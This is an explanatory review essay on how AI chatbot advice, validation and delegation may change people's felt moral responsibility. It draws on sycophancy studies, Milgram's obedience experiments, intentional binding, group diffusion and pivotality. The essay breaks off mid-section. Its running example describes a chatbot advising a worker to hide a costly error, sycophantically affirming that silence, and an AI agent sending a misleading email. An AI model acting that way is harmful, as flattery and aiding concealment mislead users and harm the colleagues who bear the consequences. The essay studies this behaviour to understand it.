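# How AI advice and validation affect people's sense of moral responsibility

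## What it means to feel responsible, and how researchers measure it

People are morally responsible for an act when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. They have always asked friends, relatives and priests for moral guidance, and many now ask AI chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which 30% of teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of respondents under 30 had used one for relationship advice. Psychologists, economists and philosophers study whether these conversations change how responsible people feel for their choices. Much of the theory comes from older research on obedience, group decisions and automation, while the experiments with AI chatbots date mostly from the 2020s.

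### A hidden mistake

Ruth orders stock for a small company. Last week she entered the wrong quantity, which cost the company £4,000. Her colleague Owen, who runs the budget, does not know where the money went and will have to explain the shortfall to their manager. Ruth can tell him about the mistake or keep quiet.

Suppose Ruth has not yet decided what to do and asks a chatbot, which recommends keeping quiet. This is advice, a response that recommends one option before the user chooses. Now suppose Ruth has already kept quiet for a week and asks whether she was wrong. The chatbot replies that she was under pressure and did what she had to do. This is affirmation (many researchers call it validation), a response that tells users their own action is right. Affirmation can also come before the act. If Ruth writes "I'm not going to tell him, is that fair?" and the chatbot says yes, it has approved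 a plan she made herself.

Delegation goes further than advice or validation because the AI system acts on the person's behalf. Ruth might give an AI agent access to her email and tell it to deal with Owen's questions, and the agent might send him a reply that leaves out her error. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, argues that responsibility in such cases stays with the people who delegate and design, because the system has no moral agency of its own. This argument is about who is responsible, and Ruth may not feel that she is.

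Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for a model's habit of affirming users' actions, perspectives and self-image. They are concerned with affirmation beyond what the case warrants. Some affirmation is deserved, and if Ruth had confessed and then asked whether she did right, a yes would have been accurate. Affirmation can even take the form of disagreement, as when a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her.

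### Kinds of responsibility

Ruth's typing caused the loss, so she is causally responsible for it. Moral responsibility is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference with a young child, who can cause an outcome but lacks the capacities that make blame appropriate, and an adult who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. Ruth's typing mistake may be a little like flipping the switch, but her silence afterwards is not.

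Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility: control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and seems not to deserve blame. Most philosophers add that ignorance does not excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. John might be to blame for his ignorance if, for example, he had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it or ignored a warning sign above the button.

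Advice leaves Ruth's control largely intact, since she can read it and confess anyway. It is harder to say whether she meets the knowledge condition, which is usually thought to include some awareness of the act's moral significance. Philosophers disagree about what that awareness requires. Some require a belief that the act is wrong, while others require only awareness of the features that make it wrong. If the chatbot convinces Ruth that silence is fine, she no longer believes that she is doing wrong, but she still knows that Owen will answer for her error. Only philosophers who require the belief would grant her the beginnings of an excuse. Even that excuse seems weak if Ruth got her reassuring answer by leaving Owen out of the question, because she would then have caused her own ignorance, as John did with his booklet.

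Felt responsibility is how far Ruth herself sees the silence as hers to answer for, whatever anyone else thinks. She may deserve all the blame and still feel that the chatbot made the decision. Guilt is different, because she could accept that the choice was entirely hers and feel no guilt if she thinks it was the right one. Other people's blame depends on what they know. If Owen never finds out that she kept silent, he will blame nobody, or the wrong person. Owen is also the one currently accountable, meaning that he must explain himself to a manager who can impose consequences, though he did nothing wrong.

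Legal liability is separate from moral blame. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, which draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, describes legal responsibility as an obligation to repair damage or compensate for losses, typically under civil law. Ruth's employer might have to absorb the £4,000 while Ruth owes nothing, even though she deserves blame for her silence.

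### Does responsibility move or shrink?

If Ruth feels less responsible after consulting the chatbot, she may think that the AI, or the company behind it, is responsible for part of what she did. Or she may think that there is less responsibility overall. The difference matters to Owen because Ruth can at least point him to somebody else if she thinks they share responsibility. If there seems to be less responsibility overall, nobody may think they owe him an explanation.

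Researchers do not always keep these possibilities apart. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, summarise evidence that people's sense of their own agency tends to fall when they perceive an AI system as more of an agent, even if their actual control stays the same. They also write that people transfer responsibility to AI. But people would also feel less responsible if responsibility had shrunk rather than moved, so evidence of a transfer has to include how responsible they think the AI is.

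One way to measure felt responsibility is to ask people to divide it between themselves and their adviser. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, did this after a die-rolling task in which participants could earn more by lying. On their scale, 0 meant "I am fully responsible", 50 meant equal shares and 100 meant that the adviser was fully responsible. Among participants who knew whether their adviser was a human or an AI, the average answer was 27.59.

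The trouble is that the total on such a scale never changes. Whatever participants give up, the adviser receives. Imagine four people who would each have rated their own responsibility at 90 out of 100 had they decided alone. After hearing from an AI they rate themselves and the AI separately, and they would answer the split scale in proportion to those two ratings. (The numbers are invented.)

| What changed | Own rating | Rating of the AI | Answer on the split scale |
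|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility moved | 60 | 30 | 33 |
| Responsibility shrank | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI shares blame, own responsibility unchanged | 90 | 45 | 33 |

On the split scale, someone who has lost a third of their felt responsibility looks identical to someone who has lost none. Someone who feels fully responsible but also holds the AI responsible looks as if they had shifted a third of their responsibility to it. Leib and colleagues also had no baseline for this question, since participants without advice had no adviser to share responsibility with and did not answer it. The average is a poor guide to individuals too, because the standard deviation was 36.60. More than half of the answers must therefore have fallen below 20 or above 80, so few people can have felt the roughly one-quarter share that the mean suggests.

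In a drone task, researchers have had participants rate each party's responsibility separately, which lets the total rise or fall. With a comparison group that decides without AI, researchers can in principle tell whether responsibility moved from the person to the AI or shrank overall. But a 60 for oneself and a 60 for software may not mean the same thing, and asking about the software's responsibility may suggest an idea that participants did not already have. People may also say they accept responsibility because it is the respectable answer. In driving research described in MIT Sloan Management Review, respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car, yet their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

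### Guilt, apologies and punishment

Leib and colleagues also asked participants how guilty they felt, again from 0 to 100. A guilt rating combines two judgements, that I did this and that it was wrong, and it drops when either weakens. If Ruth feels less guilty after a chatbot tells her that she did nothing bad, a researcher cannot tell from the rating whether she now feels less responsible for her silence or thinks it was less wrong. People who reported their die roll honestly had no lie to feel guilty about, so a group's average guilt rating depends on how many people lied as well as how guilty the liars felt.

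Repair intentions are closer to what Owen would care about. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants considered a conflict between people and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right. They also rated their willingness to apologise, to take action to put things right and to change their own behaviour. When the work appeared in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the abstract described the outcome as willingness to "take responsibility" and repair the conflict. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the ratings in the 2025 version are about being right and making amends, so felt responsibility has to be inferred from them. Ruth might apologise to keep the peace while sure that she was right, or feel wholly responsible and say nothing because she fears for her job.

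A written apology is at least an action. Fortune (2026) reports that 800 participants in this research talked with an AI model about a real conflict and then wrote a letter to the other person involved. Researchers can look for an apology or an admission of fault in such letters, but they have to decide what counts. People can write "I'm sorry you were upset" without admitting fault, and some apologise out of habit. Writing a letter in a study is also easier than facing Owen in person.

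Economists who study blame by others often use costly punishment. They give observers some money and let them spend part of it to reduce another person's earnings. An observer of Ruth's case might, say, pay £1 to take £3 from her. Because punishing costs the observer money, it is more than a stated opinion. But it doesn't measure how responsible Ruth feels, and the amount also depends on the observer's temper and the price of punishing. The method is also harder to use with AI because a chatbot has no earnings to lose. If observers fine Ruth less because she followed a chatbot's advice, they may be blaming the AI, or they may be blaming everyone less. Experimenters can't tell which unless they also let observers punish the company that made the chatbot.

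### Intentional binding

All the ratings above rely on what people are willing to tell a researcher. Some psychologists have therefore looked for an indirect sign of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action. The best-known candidate is intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, demonstrated it with nine volunteers and a clock on a computer screen:

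1. The volunteer watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds.
2. In one baseline block of trials, the volunteer presses a key at a moment of their own choosing and reports where the hand was at the press. In another, a tone sounds by itself and the volunteer reports where the hand was at the tone.
3. In the test blocks, each key press produces a tone 250 milliseconds later. The volunteer reports the time of the press in one block and the time of the tone in another.
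4. The researchers subtract each volunteer's average error in the baseline blocks from the average error in the test blocks.

When the press caused the tone, people judged the press 15 milliseconds later than in the baseline and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the perceived gap shrank by 61 milliseconds. Haggard and colleagues then used a magnetic pulse over the brain's motor area to make the volunteer's hand twitch before the same tone. People judged the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier than in the baseline and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the perceived gap grew. The contrast suggested that the brain ties an action to its effect only when the action is voluntary, and researchers later treated a smaller compression as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

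A second experiment in the same paper already gave some reason for caution by showing that timing and predictability affect binding even when every key press is voluntary. The shift in the tone fell from 97 milliseconds to 11 as the delay grew from 250 to 650 milliseconds. When the delays came in an unpredictable order, the shift at the 250-millisecond delay was only 32 milliseconds.

Later critics argued that intention may have little to do with binding. Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found binding when a mechanical cause produced the effect. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, matched what people saw and felt in virtual reality and found equal binding with and without an intentional action. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce that result. In their first experiment,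 people estimated the delay before a tone at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button themselves, 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it and 308 when the button moved by itself. Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that intention does drive the effect. But Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, compared voluntary movements with passive ones of similar predictability and found that estimates were no shorter for the voluntary ones. Both produced shorter estimates than an external event did, which the researchers attributed to sensory integration and prediction.

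The methods do not agree well either. Some researchers use the clock, and others ask people directly how long the gap was. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) describes a direct comparison that found moderate evidence that the two scores are uncorrelated. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) reports that some studies find a correlation between binding and the sense of agency and others do not.

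This doesn't cast doubt on the compression itself, but it means that a difference in binding between conditions is hard to interpret unless the conditions also match in causality and predictability. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, recommend comparing active and passive movement within each condition, then testing whether that difference changes between conditions. They also object to the common practice of treating "an implicit measure of agency" as "a measure of implicit agency". In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, for instance, researchers found no binding and inferred that their participants had no implicit sense of agency, but it is at least as likely that the measure failed.

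Binding experiments are harder to apply to Ruth's case. They concern the fraction of a second between a key press and its effect, whereas her silence involves no key press and takes days to affect Owen. Even if she sent him a misleading email and felt vividly that she was pressing "send", she could still believe that the chatbot was responsible for what it said.

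## How orders and shared decisions weaken responsibility

Displacement of responsibility means treating an authority, rather than oneself, as answerable for an act. If Ruth's manager had ordered her to keep quiet, for example, she could tell Owen that she was only following orders. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible because other people take part in a decision or could act. Ruth could tell Owen that the decision wasn't hers alone if her whole team had agreed to keep quiet. Psychologists and economists studied both long before people could ask a chatbot for advice.

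### Milgram's experiments

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of punishment and learning. Each volunteer was a "teacher" who had to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock whenever the learner made a mistake on a word task. The machine had 30 switches running from 15 volts to 450, and the shocks grew stronger with each mistake. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake, but the teacher didn't know that. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) describes the version that later became standard, in which the learner demanded to leave and complained about his heart at 150 volts, and screamed at 330.

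If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prompts. He politely asked the teacher to go on, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was essential, and finally, "you have no other choice, you must continue". Of the 40 participants, 26 reached 450 volts, though psychiatrists had predicted that only about one person in a thousand would. Milgram (1963) counted everything before a refusal as obedience, even when participants were reluctant. Many sweated, laughed nervously or tried to argue their way out.

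Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, and obedience varied enormously between them. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions* includes these rates:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant does not give the shock directly | 92.5% |
| Learner in another room, protesting aloud | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30% |
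| Experimenter not present | 20.5% |
| Two experimenters who disagree | 0% |

Felt responsibility may explain only part of the difference between the versions in the table. Someone who never touches the switch can more easily think that somebody else is doing the harm, but the learner's pain is also harder to ignore when he is in the same room, and the experimenter is easier to defy once he has left. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. Obedience varied with the participant's distance from the learner and from the experimenter, and with the experimenter's legitimacy and consistency.

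After the experiment, Milgram asked participants to divide 100% of the responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that people who had refused to go on held themselves mainly responsible. Fully obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves, which is surprising if they had felt like mere instruments of his will.

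These answers have some of the problems of the split scale that Leib and colleagues used, because the shares had to add up to 100%. Participants also gave them after the event. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that this gave participants time to reflect and blame themselves, and that they may have seen the experimenter as far more responsible while they sat at the machine. People who had just refused had a reason to claim responsibility, because refusing reflected well on them.

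A 2009 experiment by the psychologist Jerry Burger gives better evidence that felt responsibility affects behaviour. Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment but stopped it at 150 volts, and 70% of participants were willing to continue past that point. The British Psychological Society reports that participants' sense of responsibility played a key role in whether they continued. Those who voiced concern for the learner needed more prompting but were no more likely to stop. In both experiments, the experimenter accepted responsibility for any harm when participants asked about it, which helped those participants displace their own.

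### Why did people obey?

Milgram's own explanation was that people under authority enter an "agentic state". Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority* defines this as seeing oneself as an agent carrying out an authority's wishes, and so absolving oneself of responsibility. Someone in this state might still find the act distressing, but would think of it as the experimenter's act.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that participants obeyed because they had come to see the experiment as worthwhile. Haslam and Reicher call this engaged followership. In their view, participants identified with science and with the experimenter as its representative, so they listened to him more than to the learner. The more participants identified with the learner, the more likely they were to stop.

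Much of Haslam, Reicher and Millard's evidence comes from the four prompts. Only the last is clearly an order, and participants almost always refused when they heard it. They were more willing to continue when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the experiment. This comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who hears the fourth prompt has already resisted the other three. The researchers therefore cite a later study in which different participants heard different prompts, and the order was still the least effective.

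Haslam and Reicher also cite how participants responded when Milgram later praised their contribution to science. One typical reply was "I am happy to have been of service". That doesn't sound like someone who thinks the act was somebody else's responsibility. But people might also say this to feel better about a disturbing experience, especially if Milgram had just offered them the justification.

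Milgram never measured how far his participants identified with anyone, so later researchers asked observers to read descriptions of the versions of his experiment and estimate how strongly each would lead participants to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where observers expected more identification with the experimenter. Haslam, Reicher and Millard then put 14 professional actors, each playing a character, through five versions of the experiment. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to give stronger shocks. This is only modest support for a link between identification and obedience, because the study had so few actors spread over five versions.

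Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state. They note that in Milgram's best-known version, observers expected participants to identify more with the learner, yet obedience was among the highest he recorded. In another experiment they cite, obedience was just as high when the researchers presented the study as a commercial marketing test, a much less noble cause. They also explain the fourth prompt's failure differently. It told participants they had no choice, which broke the experimenter's promise that they could leave at any time. They add that a polite request from a professor may well feel like an order.

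In their own experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski tried to raise participants' sense of responsibility. Half of the 80 participants taught the learner the material before testing him, while the others only tested him. The researchers expected those who had taught the learner to feel partly responsible for his mistakes and therefore be less willing to punish him. The series of shocks was shortened to stop at 150 volts, and 22.5% of the teaching group refused to finish it, compared with 10% of the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the experimenter had to prompt the teaching group significantly more often. Even if the effect is real, teaching the learner may have made participants like him more, and they may have spared him for that reason rather than because they felt responsible.

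The participants' own explanations don't fully fit either theory. In interviews after Milgram's experiments, participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and relatively few mentioned a commitment to science. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher argue that this evidence is still consistent with engaged followership. But this kind of trust provides a separate excuse. Participants who thought the shocks couldn't be dangerous were mistaken about what they were doing, which bears on the knowledge condition for moral responsibility. Because they saw no danger, they didn't need to think the experimenter was responsible for it.

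The two explanations have different implications for felt responsibility. People in the agentic state would not fully see the act as their own. Engaged followers would accept that they did it but deny that it was wrong, and Haslam and Reicher think such people even want others to hold them accountable, provided those in power approve. Both kinds of participant might report little guilt. Milgram's obedient participants assigned themselves almost as much responsibility as they assigned the experimenter, which counts against a strong version of the agentic state but doesn't show that they obeyed enthusiastically.

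### What acting under orders feels like

People who say they were only following orders may be making excuses, so *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) used intentional binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency based on how long people judge the gap between an action and its effect to be. If orders weaken the sense of agency, people should judge this gap as longer when they act under orders.

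The participants in the first experiment were women, who took turns in pairs as "agent" and "victim". In the free-choice condition, the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to harm the other woman in return for 5p. In some pairs the harm was taking the 5p from the victim, and in others it was giving her a painful electric shock. Unlike Milgram's, these shocks were real. In the coercive condition, the experimenter stood next to the agent and told her what to do on each trial. Every key press produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay.

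Agents estimated the gap at an average of 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Their estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those they gave when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. Caspar and colleagues conclude that people who obey may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones.

In a second experiment, 20 women also rated how responsible they had felt, from 0 to 100:

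| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Free choice | 87 |
| Pressing a key without orders about harm | 56 |
| Following orders | 35 |
| Experimenter presses the participant's finger | 18 |

The fall from 87 to 35 is much larger than Milgram's data would suggest, though his participants rated themselves only once, while these women could compare being free with being under orders. The brain's response to the tone was also weaker under orders, and the estimated gap again increased, from 366 milliseconds to 424.5.

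Authority may not have caused all of this. Estimates were longer under orders whether the experimenter had told the agent to do harm or to refrain from it, so the effect was not a reaction to the harm itself. But the free-choice condition always came before the coercive one, so practice or boredom could have contributed. In the first experiment, estimates were also shorter in the free-choice condition than when agents pressed a single key whenever they liked, so having two options may strengthen the sense of agency even when nobody is giving orders. Researchers also dispute whether binding measures agency at all.

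A later paper, *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, also found that obedience lengthened the perceived time between people's actions and the results. But people differ in how much orders affect them. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues found that participants with more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, a region towards the front of the brain, kept more of their sense of agency under orders. They found a similar association with ratings of responsibility.

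In *Only giving orders?*, participants also gave the orders. They chose slightly more shocks when they commanded someone else to press the key (31.6 out of 60 on average) than when they pressed it themselves (29.2). The difference is small, but it suggests that people can find it a little easier to choose harm when someone else carries it out.

In some cases people expect to feel worse after following orders than after choosing for themselves. On the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's website, Maayan Malter, Sonia Kim and Janet Metcalfe describe experiments in which participants imagined programming a self-driving car to protect either its passenger or as many pedestrians as possible. Some participants made the choice, while others imagined that the chief executive had made it for them. All then imagined learning years later that people had died as a result, and rated how responsible,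 guilty and regretful they would feel. Those who had followed orders expected to feel more culpable, and some explained that they should have pushed back. The researchers found the same in a scenario about a mayor who followed a governor's orders on COVID-19 policy.

When participants judged somebody else, the result reversed, and they blamed people who had chosen for themselves more than people who had obeyed. So people who guess how someone else feels after following orders may get it backwards. The cases were imagined, neither option was clearly right, and the rating mixed responsibility with guilt and regret. Someone can regret not arguing with the boss and still think the boss is mainly responsible. Even so, having someone else to blame may not always make people feel better.

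### Orders from robots

Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, found that 90% of participants pressed every switch in a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, whether the experimenter was a humanoid robot or a human. A robot should have less power over people if they obey because a fellow human is watching and might think badly of them. Participants with the robot did pause longer between switches and give shorter shocks, so they may have been more reluctant.

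*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* used a milder situation. In the first study, each of the 60 participants had a coach who used Milgram's prompts to urge them to continue a task. The coach was a person, a small humanoid Nao robot or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was either in the room or on a live video link. Participants complied with the robots, but less than with the human coach. Obeying mostly took up participants' own time, which may explain why they didn't need much of an excuse to do it.

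Neither result shows that people shifted responsibility for their actions to the robot. A human institution also always runs the laboratory, so participants may be obeying the university that put the robot there rather than the robot itself.

### Bystanders and divided choices

Responsibility can diffuse without an authority. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk about college life over an intercom, each alone in a separate room. The other voices were recordings, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported the emergency before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The students couldn't see one another, so they could not have been copying other people's calm. Darley and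 Latané concluded that the students felt less responsible when others could help.

Later researchers found similar patterns in selfish acts as well as in failures to help. Many used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a recipient who has no say. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reviews several of these experiments. In one, 26% of dictators picked the selfish option when they decided alone, but 65% did when two dictators had to agree on it. In another, lone dictators gave away 27.8% of the money, while dictators in groups of three gave 8.8%. People also seem to tip less in restaurants when they eat in groups.

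Kirchkamp and Strobel also describe an experiment in which groups of two, four, six or eight people divided 100 responsibility points among themselves after a task. People in larger groups gave themselves fewer points. This is limited evidence that they felt less responsible, because an equal share falls from 50 points in a group of two to 12.5 in a group of eight. Someone could feel just as responsible in a larger group and still have to record a lower number.

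### Pivotality

One reason people may feel less responsible in a group is that their own choice matters less. Economists call this pivotality, the difference that one person's choice makes to the probability of the outcome. For a bad outcome:

pivotality = P(bad outcome if I choose the bad option) − P(bad outcome if I choose the good option)

If I decide alone, my pivotality is 1. Suppose instead that three people take a majority vote, and each of the other two picks the bad option with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If I vote for the bad option, it wins with probability 0.75, because it loses only if both of the others vote against it. If I vote against it, it wins with probability 0.25, because both of the others must vote for it. My pivotality is the difference, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. This equals the probability that the other two votes split, which is the only case in which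 my vote decides the result.

With five voters, my vote decides the result only if the other four split two against two. There are 6 ways for that to happen out of 16 equally likely combinations, so my pivotality is 0.375. It falls much faster if the others lean heavily one way:

| Number of voters | Others pick the bad option with probability 0.5 | Others pick it with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
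| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.049 |

The last column is a version of the familiar excuse that it would have happened anyway. If four colleagues are almost certain to vote for hiding a mistake, a fifth can join them and accurately say that voting the other way would probably have changed nothing. But if all five vote to hide it, they have done it together and can still be to blame, even though no single vote decided the result. Moral responsibility therefore can't depend only on whether a person's vote was pivotal, although that may still explain a good deal of how responsible people feel.

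Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested whether people act differently when their decisions have less influence on an algorithm's choice. Participants in the role of "dictator" made 30 decisions about dividing money with another participant. An algorithm learned from these decisions and made a 31st, which determined half of the pair's total pay. The algorithm learned either from that dictator's decisions alone or also from those of one or 99 other dictators.

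Dictators chose more selfishly when the algorithm also learned from other people. They may have taken more money because their choices now had less effect on their future pay. To test this, Klockmann and colleagues added a group of dictators who were the only people training their algorithm, which decided the pay of a different pair. These dictators had nothing to gain from what they taught the algorithm, yet they did not behave more selfishly than dictators whose algorithm decided their own pay. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people became more selfish because they felt less responsible for others' pay. They infer this feeling from how people divided the money.

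People can also hand the whole decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one player, the dictator, choose between an equal split among four people and an unfair one that favoured the dictator and a second player over two recipients. The dictator could also delegate the choice to the second player. Recipients could then pay to reduce the other players' earnings. When the second player chose the unfair split, recipients punished mainly that player and largely spared the dictator who had delegated, even though the dictator had made the unfair result possible and benefited from it.

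Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based on dislike of inequality or on repaying unkindness. As a hypothetical example, suppose the second player picks the unfair split 40% of the time. Delegating raises its probability from 0 to 40%, and the second player's choice raises it from 40% to 100%. But the punishments reflect how recipients saw the dictator, not how responsible the dictator felt.

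### Sharing a decision with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel's own experiment measured felt responsibility directly, using a dictator game with 399 participants. Dictators chose between a fair option that gave everyone €10 and an unfair one that gave the dictator €12 and the recipient €2. Some dictators decided alone, while others decided with a second person who would receive the same payment as they did, and the unfair split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second person's choice, picking each option as often as earlier human dictators had, and the participants knew this.

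People who decided alone made selfish choices least often, those with a computer partner more often, and those with a human partner most often. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that sharing a choice with a computer makes people more selfish.

The ratings of responsibility are more informative. Dictators imagined that the unfair split had gone ahead and rated their own responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those with a human partner felt clearly less responsible than people who decided alone, by 14 points. Those with a computer partner averaged about 2 points lower still, which is not a real difference from having a human partner. This result did not support Kirchkamp and Strobel's prediction that, because a computer has no free will and cannot answer for anything, people would feel more responsible when paired with one.

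Dictators rated their own and their partner's responsibility on separate scales, so a higher rating for one did not require a lower rating for the other. They rated a computer partner about 15 points less responsible than a human partner, and most of this gap came from dictators who had picked the fair option. Dictators paired with a computer did not take more responsibility themselves to make up the difference, so they assigned less responsibility in total than those paired with a person.

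Pivotality cannot easily explain the lower ratings. Participants rated their responsibility while imagining that both dictators had chosen the unfair option. In that case, either dictator could have prevented the unfair split by choosing differently, so each made as much difference as a lone dictator would have. Participants may have been thinking back to the moment of choosing, when they could not be sure what their partner would do. At that point a dictator with a partner is less pivotal than a lone one, because the partner may choose the fair option and prevent the unfair split. Or participants may have felt less responsible simply because somebody else made the same choice.

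Expected guilt differed little between the groups. Dictators who decided alone expected to feel about 5 points guiltier than those with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and those with a human partner expected almost the same guilt as those with a computer. So people can feel less responsible for an unfair result without feeling noticeably less guilty about it, which is another reason not to substitute one rating for the other.

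### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura treated displacement and diffusion as two parts of a larger theory, which he set out in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). He thought that most people have moral standards and usually keep to them because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. Moral disengagement is his term for the ways in which people avoid this self-condemnation while still holding the standards. He described eight:

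- People can change how they see the act. They may find a moral justification for it, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse.
- They can play down their own part in it by displacing responsibility onto an authority or diffusing it among a group.
- They can ignore or minimise the harm.
- They can change how they see the victim, by treating the victim as less than human or blaming them for what happened.

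Ruth could use several of these without help. She might call her silence "not making a fuss" or compare it with a colleague who stole from the company. She might also think £4,000 is nothing to a business, or that Owen should have checked the order.

Bandura's list also helps explain the dispute about Milgram. The agentic state is a strong form of displacement, while engaged followership looks more like moral justification, because the participant thinks the shocks serve a good purpose. Both could operate in the same person. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the procedure presented the learner's mistakes as entirely his own fault, which also made it easier to blame him. A questionnaire only about responsibility would miss most of this, because someone who finds a justification for hurting another person may do it while feeling fully responsible.

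### What carries over to AI advice

A chatbot cannot command Ruth, stand over her at work, or discipline her if she tells Owen the truth, and she can close the window whenever she likes. In Milgram's experiment, obedience fell to about one in five participants when the experimenter was absent. In the experiments by Caspar and colleagues, the coerced participants also had no real choice between keys, because someone else had already chosen for them. Ruth can still choose what to do after reading the advice. If displacement requires an authority whom people feel they must obey, a chatbot's advice should cause little of it.

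But Milgram's participants mostly resisted the one prompt that was clearly an order. They were more willing to continue when the experimenter asked politely or said the experiment needed them, and a chatbot can easily ask politely and give reasons. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the danger is that the chatbot persuades Ruth that silence is a kindness to the team. She would then feel that the choice was her own and a good one. A measure of felt responsibility would show no change, even though the advice had changed what she did.

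Some participants in Milgram's experiment trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Ruth might trust a chatbot in a similar way, assuming that it would have warned her if silence were wrong. She would only have to think that the chatbot is a good judge of such things, not that it is responsible for her silence. It is harder for a chatbot to reassure her that someone else will answer for the harm. The experimenter could tell participants that he was responsible, and he was a real person whom others could blame. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but it has no job to lose and will never have to face Owen.

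Pivotality gives even less reason to expect a change. Suppose nobody else knows about the ordering mistake, so Owen learns the truth only if Ruth confesses. Her pivotality is 1 both before and after she asks the chatbot. The advice might influence the outcome by raising the probability that she stays silent, say from 0.4 to 0.7, but it would not reduce the difference her choice makes. An adviser can't outvote Ruth or save her from the consequences of a bad vote, as a second voter can.

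Ruth might still feel less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants did, even when they imagined a result they could have prevented. A computer partner had about the same effect as a human one, but that computer made its own choice that affected the payment, whereas a chatbot that only gives advice does not. Ruth might also feel worse. If Owen loses his job, she may keep thinking she should have ignored the chatbot, much as people who imagined obeying the chief executive wished they had pushed back.

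So the older research doesn't support a simple prediction that AI advice lowers felt responsibility. The prediction is more plausible when someone with authority backs the advice. If Ruth's employer disciplined staff for ignoring the chatbot's recommendations, those recommendations would be much closer to orders, and she could blame her manager as well as the chatbot.

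## What happens when AI recommends a choice

A chatbot's advice may change what Ruth does, even though it cannot order her to keep quiet. Several research groups have given people advice from an AI and recorded what they chose. Far fewer have asked how responsible people felt, and fewer still have also asked people who received no advice.

### Why people take advice

People usually take advice to improve their decisions, yet they tend to give it too little weight. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) describes research in which people estimate a quantity, hear someone else's estimate and then stay too close to their own. One explanation is that people know their own reasons better than the adviser's. People seek advice more readily when a task is difficult. On matters of taste, such as films or restaurants, they prefer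 advisers who resemble them.

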